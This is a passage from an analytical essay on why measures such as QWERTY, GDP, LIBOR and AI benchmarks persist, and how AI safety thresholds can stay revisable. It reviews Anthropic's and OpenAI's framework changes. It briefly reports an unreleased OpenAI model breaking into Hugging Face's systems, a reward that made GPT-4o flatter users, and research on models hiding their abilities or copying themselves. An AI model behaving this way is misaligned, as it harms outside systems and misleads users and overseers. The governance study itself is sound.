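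Larsen and colleagues hope that a first standard "could be iteratively amended over time" as people notice such problems. They recognise that a perplexity limit might crowd out better rules, but expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh this risk. Their hope is reasonable for obvious errors, because no law or contract yet depends on a perplexity limit, and a company would be embarrassed to defend a model that couldn't write the letter Z.

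Other amendments would help some companies and hurt others. In the example of the two developers, switching from tokens to characters would let Developer B continue, so Developer A might prefer the old formula. Adding a measure of reinforcement learning would hurt whichever company relied on it most. If every company has to consent, any one of them can block a change. Larsen and colleagues therefore want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name one.

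Amendments would also have to come quickly. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, so a yearly review like California's would be too slow to correct a limit in that range before OpenAI passed it.

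## What made revision hard and what made it possible

Some of these measures lasted decades after critics found serious faults in them, while others were gone within days. The table lists the main cases, with the date of the first serious criticism or, for the keyboard and the 620 minimum, the first credible rival.

| Measure | Year of adoption | First serious criticism or rival | What changed | Time from criticism to change |
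|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 1873 | 1936 | Nothing in the English letter layout | None after 90 years |
| GDP | 1942, as GNP | 1934, of national income | Regular updates and several redefinitions, but no displacement | Not displaced after 92 years |
| Retail Prices Index (RPI) | 1947 | By 2019 | Newer indices took over as headline figures; redefinition due in 2030; bonds still use it | Nearly 11 years to the redefinition |
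| 620 minimum score | 1995, as a cue for review | 2000 | Software assessment displaced it in 2025 | 25 years |
| Classic FICO | Mid-1990s | 2014 | VantageScore has partly displaced it; retirement due in 2028 | 14 years, if on schedule |
| YouTube's view count | Before 2012 | By 2012 | Watch time displaced it in 2012 | Unclear, but the switch was quick |
| Engagement as a launch test | By 2012 | By 2016 | Ranking formulas changed often, the test much less | Not displaced after 10 years |
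| US dollar LIBOR | 1986 | 2012 | Repairs in 2013, then displacement by SOFR in 2023 | 11 years |
| Race term in kidney equations | 1999 | By 2020 | Redefinition in 2021, compulsory for transplant hospitals in 2022 | About 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | February 2026 | OpenAI dropped it; some developers continued | Immediate at OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | July 2025 | A revised version replaced it in one major ranking | 15 months |
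| GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward | April 2025 | Within days | OpenAI restored the previous model | About 4 days |
| 10^26 compute threshold | 2023 | 2025 | Nothing yet | Too early to judge |

Nearly all of these measures have changed in some way, so "unrevisable" is too strong for most of them. But a different measure has rarely replaced a widely used one in decisions.

### Eight possible obstacles

Eight features of these cases could plausibly explain the delays. The next table counts how often each feature appears in two groups of four measures. People replaced or removed the measures in the first group: the 620 minimum, LIBOR, the race term and YouTube's view count. Those in the second still have their main role: QWERTY, GDP, the RPI in bond contracts and engagement as a launch test. Neither group includes classic FICO, which lenders are still replacing, or the AI measures, which are too new.

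| Feature | Replaced measures that had it | Persistent measures that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts or laws name the metric | 2 (620, LIBOR) | 2 (GDP, RPI) |
| Many parties must move together | 1 (LIBOR) | 4 |
| A long comparison series would break | 1 (LIBOR) | 2 (GDP, RPI) |
| Revision shifts money between identifiable parties | 2 (LIBOR, view count) | 3 (GDP, RPI, launch test) |
| Nobody has authority to revise, or whoever has it gains from the status quo | 0 | 3 (QWERTY, GDP, launch test) |
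| People have built skills and tools on it | 4 | 4 |
| Analysts can judge rivals only on data the old metric selected | 1 (620) | 2 (QWERTY, launch test) |
| The metric changes what it measures | 3 (620, LIBOR, view count) | 1 (launch test) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, correcting patients' waiting times changed their places in a queue but didn't move money. Counting that as moving money would put three measures on each side of that row.

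Skills and tools can't explain the difference between the groups, because all eight measures had them. Contracts and laws don't explain it either. They mattered more for the form a revision took. The terms of British bonds, for example, allowed the RPI to be redefined but not displaced.

Money was also at stake in both groups. The fixed spread removed most of the reason to fight over LIBOR's replacement, but holders of index-linked gilts will get no compensation for the RPI's redefinition, which had to wait for the protected bonds to mature.

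Unexpectedly, measures that changed what they measured were more common among those that people replaced than among those that they kept. Misleading thumbnails and manipulated interest rates gave critics evidence that anyone could understand. GDP's omission of unpaid work has caused no comparable scandal.

Two features separate the groups fairly well: many parties need to move together, and no one is both able and willing to order a change. QWERTY, GDP's role in treaties, and engagement as a launch test have both features, and none has been displaced. LIBOR had the coordination problem, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could give everyone the same end date. Similarly, users of the RPI can't move one at a time, but the Statistics Authority could set a date for a new formula once the Chancellor's power to refuse was due to lapse.

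Revision also seems to go faster when users don't have to coordinate the switch. Laboratories could adopt the new kidney equation one at a time, and that change took far less time than replacing LIBOR. The mortgage regulator made faster progress once it let each lender switch separately.

One weakness of the result for authority is that authority is easier to recognise after someone has used it. In 2016 the FCA was trying hard to persuade banks to stay on the LIBOR panels, and an observer might well have concluded that nobody could end the rate. If LIBOR had survived, we would now treat the same facts as evidence that nobody was in charge. A fairer test would record who has authority before anyone knows the outcome. The compute thresholds allow such a test, because the European threshold is easier to change than the American ones. If authority matters as much as the older cases suggest, the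 European threshold should change first.

### Where the AI measures fall

AI benchmarks face few of these obstacles. No treaty or bond refers to a coding test score, and developers have a reason to switch tests once models score near the maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models reach this point within months on some tests that were expected to last for years. GDP has no maximum, so it can't become saturated in this way.

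Even so, some old benchmarks persist. Baack and colleagues point out that MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from 2020, was still the tenth most popular benchmark in developers' 2025 announcements, although critics had found errors in its answer key. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists it among the tests that Google DeepMind and Anthropic used for new models in February 2026. This is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a developer can easily report MMLU next to a dozen newer tests, whereas a bond's payments can be tied to only one index. A benchmark would be harder to drop if a law or a purchasing contract required a particular score on it.

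An AI developer has full authority to change its reward specification. The difficulties it faces are the last two in the table. To test a new reward, the developer has to rely partly on people whose tastes the old one influenced. It may also benefit from keeping the old reward. If users stay longer with a model that flatters them, the developer has the same reason to keep rewarding approval as a social media platform has to keep measuring engagement.

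Compute thresholds are set in law, but someone in each jurisdiction has the power to change them. Companies just below a threshold, however, have reason to lobby against changing it.

The proposed perplexity limit would have from the start the two features that best separate the groups: revising it would require joint action, and nobody could order that action. Unlike GDP and QWERTY, though, the limit does not yet have anything that depends on it.

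### What the economists explain

The economists' account, which began with keyboards, is mainly about users who gain from doing what other users do. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates the mechanism with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. By the time the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the share of red by less than 0.1 percentage points. The share soon settles at a value that could be almost anything.

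Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to this than markets are. Political action usually needs many people to act together, and formal rules are often deliberately hard to change. Both obstacles apply to revising an EU deficit limit or a state law on AI. Those who hold power can also use it to get more. And it is often unclear whether a policy has worked, so mistakes are harder to spot than in a market, where a typewriter company that chose badly would have seen its sales fall.

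Expectations also matter. David (1994) extends his argument from technologies to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* and emphasises that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. LIBOR is a good example, since the announcement of an end date changed what everyone expected long before it changed any contract.

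Economists' models of adoption usually assume that people choose a standard because it is useful to them. This assumption leaves out cases where people keep a number because they distrust one another, or where they have to accept a number that somebody else chose.

### Porter on numbers and distrust

The historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that people insist on numerical rules where they don't trust each other's judgement. An expert's opinion may be enough within a close-knit group, but strangers and opponents want a method they can check, which is why he calls quantification "a technology of distance".

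His main example is the cost-benefit analysis of dams and canals by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built many of them and had long made loose estimates of their value. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at the figures. In 1936 a flood control act required a project's benefits to exceed its costs for approval. Electricity companies and railways, which didn't want competition from public dams and waterways, then sent representatives to the hearings to question the Corps about its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. They stopped few projects, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a figure as a matter of professional judgement.

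A dispute over the Kings River in California did more to make the method uniform. The Corps, responsible for flood control, and the Bureau of Reclamation, responsible for irrigation, both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive gave the project to whichever agency's purpose would produce the greater benefits, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. After the fight, which lasted more than a decade, the government worked towards a single method, and the agencies recruited economists to apply it.

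In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accounting argued that published accounts often misled investors and that an accountant's own interpretation would serve them better. Regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. The 620 credit score changed from a prompt for closer review into a rule in much the same way.

Porter adds to the economists' account a reason to keep a number that everyone knows is crude. The alternative may be to trust an official or a rival, and a crude rule at least limits what they can do. Distrust therefore seems to make revision harder too, because changing a formula also requires judgement. The investors who accused Argentina of bad faith might have objected even if its new GDP figures had been perfect.

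Distrust can also force a metric to change. After the LIBOR scandal, the market moved to a rate that outsiders could check against recorded transactions. The Corps also had to revise its methods because outsiders doubted them. Porter's argument is therefore a better guide to which kind of metric people will adopt than to how long they will keep it. It predicts that where trust is low, people will move towards measures that outsiders can check, as California did when it chose training compute over a test of what a model can do. It explains little about QWERTY, because nobody needed to trust a keyboard layout.

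### Espeland and Sauder on reactivity

Reactivity is the tendency of people to change what they do because someone is measuring them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in the rankings of American universities that the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* publishes every year. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that a change in position can lead to champagne and bonuses at one school and to emergency meetings at another. Most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence, but can't ignore them because a school's position affects how many students apply and what its alumni think of it.

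A typist can choose which keyboard to learn, but a university can't choose which ranking its applicants consult. Those applicants may know little about the ranking's faults, so the people who understand the metric best aren't the ones who could abandon it. Mortgage applicants with thin credit files and YouTube creators are in the same position as the university.

Reactivity can also make a measure look more accurate than it is. Suppose a ranking gives schools credit for rejecting a large share of applicants. Two equally good schools each have 1,000 places and 4,000 applicants, so each rejects 75%. By chance, one ranks slightly higher in the first year. If 1,000 more people then apply to it and 1,000 fewer apply to the other, the rejection rates become 80% and about 67%. The ranking now appears to have identified a real difference. The leading school may also attract better students, which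 would make the difference real. As in the urn example, a chance early lead grows, but here the measure itself causes the growth.

When people change their behaviour to fit a ranking, the ranking becomes harder to criticise than LIBOR was, because the evidence increasingly supports it. But this effect, called reactivity, can't generally explain why measures persist, since the measures that were replaced had changed behaviour more often than those that lasted. The effect may depend on whether people cheat, which discredits the measure, or sincerely become what it rewards.

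### Voinea on metrics as infrastructure

Voinea combines these ideas in a list of 11 layers. It starts with the value people care about, continues through the proxy, its data and the rewards attached to the number, and ends with revision, meaning who can audit, contest, change or retire the measure. Economists' models of keyboards have no revision layer because nobody is in charge of keyboards. Revision corresponds to the feature that best separates the measures in the table, so the framework is useful here because it includes that layer.

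One of its predictions is that the vaguer the underlying value, the more a metric will come to define it. The contrast between engagement and kidney function supports this. Researchers could measure kidney function directly and so show what each equation got wrong, but nobody has an equally direct way to check whether a video was worth watching. But typing speed is easy to measure, and QWERTY has still outlasted everything else in the table.

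One of Voinea's own examples, ESG ratings, complicates the prediction. These ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance issues, which is a very vague target. Yet rival agencies give the same company quite different scores, mostly because they measure the same things in different ways, and no single rating has become the default. A vague goal can therefore lead to competition between metrics as well as to the dominance of one. Voinea accepts that having several metrics makes each one easier to contest but slows decisions.

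Voinea suggests testing the framework on metrics that stayed local and easy to change despite being useful. Few of the cases compared here are of that kind.

### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

QWERTY, GDP and credit scores are standard examples of lock-in because they lasted. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how misleading it can be to choose cases by their outcome. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that this control had helped the economies grow.

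Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they restricted labour, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much broader sample they accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed workers just as often as fast-growing ones, but few people had looked at them. Geddes adds that a simple comparison like this can't prove the original theory false.

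People had built skills and tools on the replaced measures as well as on all four persistent ones. Anyone who looked only at the persistent measures could easily make the same mistake and conclude that skills and tools lock a metric in.

Including LIBOR and the kidney equation therefore helps. Geddes similarly credits Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions for comparing France, Russia and China with countries where revolution did not occur. But the replacement of LIBOR and the race term became famous partly because it was difficult or controversial, and metrics that organisations dropped quietly leave few records.

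SPEC CPU, a set of programs that engineers use to compare processors, is a less dramatic example. A new version replaced the 2017 one in May 2026, and most of its programs are new, according to *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026). Researchers had good reason to want stability. Simulating one full run of a program on a proposed chip can take weeks or months, so they have to work out which short samples represent the whole, and they must do this again for a new set of programs. *SPEC CPU* (2026) credits the new version to a committee that had four chairs while the work was under way. This supports the idea that having somebody in charge is important, although a nine-year gap would be far too long for an AI benchmark.

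Better samples exist for AI benchmarks, but they also have gaps. Baack and colleagues did not select benchmarks by how long they had lasted, and most of those they recorded were recent. But their data omit any test that developers had abandoned before 2025, so they can't be used to determine how long a typical benchmark lasts. Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks in 61 developers' reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five, so their results on saturation are mainly about tests that had already succeeded.

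It can be hard to tell whether a developer has dropped a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on the science test GPQA Diamond. Their developers may not have run the test, or may have run it without publishing the result.

How common entrenchment looks also depends on which metrics are compared. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that arguments about bias often turn out to be disagreements over which cases to compare. Entrenchment must be rare among all metrics ever proposed, but it may be normal among those named in a law or a long-term contract. Several hundred alternatives to GDP, for example, have disappeared without being used in a treaty. Metrics named in laws and long-term contracts are more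 relevant to AI rules, but nobody seems to have compiled a full list of them.

### Eight cases are very few

The counts in the table could easily be due to chance. Three of the eight measures had nobody able and willing to change them, and all three are persistent. If that feature had nothing to do with persistence, the probability of all three falling in the persistent group would be:

(4 × 3 × 2) / (8 × 7 × 6) = 24/336 = 1/14, or about 7%

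The need for many parties to move together gives the same figure, 7%. That would be suggestive if it were the only feature tested, but the table has eight, and testing more features makes it more likely that at least one will seem to matter by luck. If each feature had a 1-in-14 chance of separating the groups this well by luck, and the features were unrelated, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (13/14)^8, or about 45%.

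The argument that authority and coordination matter therefore depends more on the history of each case than on the counts, which can't provide the same evidence about causes. Users of LIBOR told the FCA that they stayed because others did, and they began to leave in earnest after an end date was announced. This evidence comes from one market, though, and the same mechanism may not work where no regulator has similar leverage.

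### When a metric lasts because it is good enough

A measure may also last because replacing it isn't worth the trouble. Over half of the world's railway routes, for example, use a track width, or gauge, of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from the coal tramways he happened to have worked on near Newcastle. Puffert explains that most engineers have since thought a wider track would be better. But a railway that shares its neighbours' gauge can run trains straight through, and for most companies that has been worth more than a better width, so keeping the gauge has usually been sensible.

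This objection is strongest when the proposed replacement is only slightly better or serves a different purpose. It applies to QWERTY, whose rivals offer a gain of a few per cent, and to GDP as a measure of output. It is weaker for the RPI, which the statisticians who produce it consider defective.

"Good enough" also depends on who is judging. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence don't account for winners and losers. An inflation index that runs too high benefits holders of inflation-linked bonds at taxpayers' expense. If the bondholders' gain equals the taxpayers' loss, economists would not call the index inefficient, but the taxpayers still have a reasonable complaint.

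The best way to tell whether people keep a measure because it is good or because switching is hard is to see what they do when switching becomes easier. Hardly any typists changed layout after computers made it easier, but many mortgage lenders adopted VantageScore soon after their regulator allowed it. QWERTY therefore seems good enough for most typists, while the rules did much to sustain Classic FICO's long monopoly. GDP has not had such a test, because no group of governments has yet offered to accept another measure in a deficit rule or a loan agreement.

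## Ways to keep AI measures revisable, and their costs

Few laws or contracts depend on an AI measure yet, so the people who design one can still decide how others will change it. They have to let thresholds be updated, since a fixed one may become outdated, without letting a company weaken its own threshold just before it would apply.

### Version numbers and retirement criteria

A version number identifies which version of a test produced a score. Without one, even specialists can be unsure which version was used. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their study of saturation did not capture changes to a benchmark's questions or procedures, so some of the scores they compared may have come from different versions of the same test.

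Akhtar and colleagues also want benchmark makers to decide at the design stage what will lead them to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Their definition of saturation suggests retiring a test when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is below 1.96 standard errors and the scores are near the ceiling. If those models score 90% and 86% on a test with 1,000 questions, the usual formula for the standard error gives a limit of 2.8 points, so the 4-point gap is large enough to keep the test. The formula that Akhtar and colleagues prefer gives a limit of 16 points, so the test would be retired. Benchmark makers therefore need to choose the formula in advance, or they could pick whichever one gives the result they want.

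The condition about the ceiling matters because leading models can also bunch together at low scores. If five models all score about 30%, the test may still separate their successors. Akhtar and colleagues call such a test stagnant rather than saturated, but their index doesn't distinguish the two because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A retirement rule would need a separate estimate of the ceiling, for example from an audit that counts faulty questions.

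Retiring a benchmark breaks the record of scores, although methods for linking benchmarks can partly repair it. Developers also have a reason to call for retiring tests on which their models do badly. A saturated test can still be useful as a minimum check. If every current model refuses to help build a weapon, for example, only the old test would show that a later model had become worse and agreed to help.

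### Running old and new measures side by side

An overlap period lets people see how two measures differ before they give up the old one. LIBOR and its successor ran side by side for about five years. In AI, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers two of METR's measures in one update, the time horizon and a broader capability index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. A second measure is useful here because capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of the paper's full title.

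Running a second evaluation adds testing costs. If a full evaluation costs $50,000 per model, a second one on 20 models costs another $1 million. Having two official scores also lets people choose the more flattering one, as American mortgage lenders can now do. A rule stating which score counts on which date can prevent this.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law but leaves it in force if lawmakers do nothing.

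Sunset clauses have a mixed record in the United States. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two, one of which let the government demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that officials were using that power to collect phone records in bulk. When the provision expired in June 2015, Congress restored it but banned bulk collection. The deadlines led to real reform only after a scandal had given legislators a reason to act.

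Reviews can also fail to happen. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency kept its 1978 limit for lead for 30 years. An environmental group sued, a court ordered a review, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%. A duty to review a number may achieve little unless someone outside the agency can enforce it.

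Frequent reviews can take up time needed to improve the measures themselves. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks originally called for full assessments of its models every three months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company extended the interval to six months in 2024 because staff were spending their time running evaluations instead of improving them.

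For a safety threshold, a review clause is usually safer than an expiry date. If the threshold lapsed, companies that preferred no rule would gain from any delay in the legislature. A law could also lower a compute threshold automatically, for instance by dividing it by three every year unless a regulator decided otherwise, to match improvements in training methods. That would keep the threshold from going out of date through inaction, but if methods improved more slowly than expected, it would gradually cover weaker models.

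### A named body with power to amend

In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the EPA to set a lead limit that protects public health, so the agency could change the number without a new law. The European Commission has a similar power over its compute threshold, whereas California's technology department can only advise.

The lead case also weakens the argument that authority is what makes revision possible, because the EPA had authority throughout those 30 years. An agency also needs staff, evidence and some pressure to act.

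An agency that can tighten a threshold quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, perhaps after an election or a lobbying campaign. Legislators can limit this by letting the agency move the threshold only within a set range. The narrower the range, the sooner the agency will have to go back to the legislature.

### Several measures in place of one

Kaplan argues that any complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the drawbacks of pretraining loss, and other measures could do part of that. But someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated:

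| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either test is enough to flag a model | 4% | 19% |
| Both tests must flag it | 36% | 1% |

Choosing between "either" and "both" matters more here than modestly improving one of the tests. In practice the gain from a second test would probably be smaller, because AI tests tend to measure similar abilities and so produce similar errors. If the rule doesn't specify how to combine the results, a company can emphasise whichever one suits it.

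### Rules that refer to a maintained standard

A law can require developers to follow the current edition of a standard instead of specifying a number or a test in its own text. The terms of index-linked gilts similarly name the RPI but not its formula.

In 2024, Anthropic similarly stopped listing particular tests in its policy and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. In 2026 it also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, which it had found "overly rigid". Anthropic concedes that, as a result, developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

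Whoever maintains the standard also gains some power over the law. If a statute covered every model above a certain score on a private company's index, that company could change which models were covered by adjusting the index's weights. American federal regulations avoid this by citing a particular edition of an outside standard. The regulator then has to adopt each new edition, and many regulations still cite old ones.

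### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

So far, the danger has been that a measure is too hard to change. The safety policies of AI companies have the opposite problem, because the company that sets each threshold is also the one it restricts. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since 2023. These were the most important changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards; Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
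| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for each safety level before reaching the one below |
| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Company plans and recommendations for the whole industry replace the commitment to halt unilaterally |
| May 2026 | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changes |
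| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research changes |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. It excluded insiders, for example, because it thought the main danger from these models was that many users would get access without safeguards, and theft by a few employees would barely change that danger. But it made this change eight days before it first applied the standard. Even if the reason was sound, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had relaxed the standard because it was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

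The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version keeps firm commitments to delay only for cases where Anthropic has a clear lead in building highly capable AI, or where all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

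This is the same coordination problem that kept banks using LIBOR. But a bank that dropped LIBOR on its own would have lost business without making the market safer, whereas a developer that pauses at least stops adding to the danger. Whether the world would be safer overall depends on how quickly competitors would catch up and how careful they would be.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The change also removed a "forcing function", a rule that makes a company develop safeguards in time because it can't proceed without them. Creating one was among the original aims of such policies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an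 essay by someone who helped devise them in 2023. Anthropic now relies on a public roadmap of safety goals to create that pressure, but missing a goal does not stop the company from training a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals online with their original wording and dates, so readers can at least see when a goal has slipped.

### A threshold that changed as the company approached it

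The July 2026 revision shows why timing matters. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the overall pace of progress, so that two years' normal progress takes one. For example, if effective computing power, which combines hardware and better methods, normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

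On 8 July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress is accelerating. Progress that stayed steady because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count, because that trend might well continue without speeding up, and the threshold was meant to identify AI that was rapidly improving itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this clarification among the changes to the policy.

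That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. However, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In the example above, 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, much like the difference in risk between credit scores of 619 and 620.

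On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's findings, that the company already appeared to have crossed it.

This history is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. But the decision restricted the company less than it would have under the old policy, because the February revision had removed the general commitment to halt without adequate safeguards. Outsiders also can't fully check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers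 speed up. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels to concentrate on "high" and "critical", and added research categories such as whether a model can hide its abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as more focused, with stronger requirements for reducing risks.

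Critics focused on a clause about competitors. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Safety experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework covered only dangers that OpenAI could name and measure. This is a limitation, but a threshold for dangers nobody can describe would be hard to apply.

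In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

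The old threshold therefore still affected what OpenAI did while the company was rewriting the document. It is less clear who was maintaining the framework. The 2023 draft assigned a Preparedness team to maintain it and recommend changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which the company disputes.

California's SB 53 places a modest limit on such revisions. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not stop it from weakening the framework. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and evaluators working inside AI companies.

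### A worked amendment rule

Suppose a law covers any AI model that scores at least 150 on a public capability index. An amendment rule could read:

1. A public agency may change the index or the threshold. Anyone may propose a change, but nobody with a financial interest in an AI developer may vote on it.
2. Before a change, the agency must test at least ten models with the old and new versions, publish both sets of results and explain which errors the change would correct. If the change would relax the threshold, an outside reviewer must repeat the tests.
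3. A change takes effect after 90 days. In an emergency, the agency may tighten the threshold after 14 days, but this lapses after 180 days unless the agency confirms it through the normal process.
4. Old scores stay on record with their version number, next to the restated ones. A relaxed threshold does not apply to a model that the agency is already assessing.
5. The agency must review the threshold every year. If it misses the date, the old threshold stays in force and anyone may ask a court to order a review.

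Restating the threshold is the most technical step. Here are four of the ten models, with invented scores:

| Model | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| P | 140 | 52 |
| Q | 148 | 57 |
| R | 153 | 61 |
| S | 160 | 68 |

The old threshold of 150 lies two-fifths of the way from Q to R, so the equivalent on the new index is 57 + 2/5 × 4 = 58.6. The rule still covers models R and S but not P and Q. If the agency thinks Q is dangerous, it can set the threshold at 56, but it must announce that lowering the threshold by those 2.6 points makes the rule stricter. The spread adjustment for LIBOR similarly kept the change of measure separate from any change in what people owed.

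Under such a rule, Anthropic's July revision would have taken effect on 6 October. METR would have judged the company's July models by the earlier wording. The result might have been the same under the new wording, but readers would have seen both results, so they could have compared them.

The 14-day procedure exists because AI can change faster than ordinary rule-making can keep up with. For example, at its recent pace, OpenAI could cross a perplexity limit before a 90-day notice period ended.

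If the threshold is easier to tighten than to relax, the law may over the years come to cover many harmless models, whose developers will have to pay for tests and reports. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept a similar drawback when they propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, partly because companies may relabel what they do to escape the limit. That preference makes sense if a missed danger could be catastrophic and an unnecessary test only costs money. It would be harder to defend if the tests became so expensive that only the largest companies could afford them.

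The agency would also need access to models before release and staff who can run the tests. If it had to rely on developers' scores, the developers would control the evidence for every amendment.
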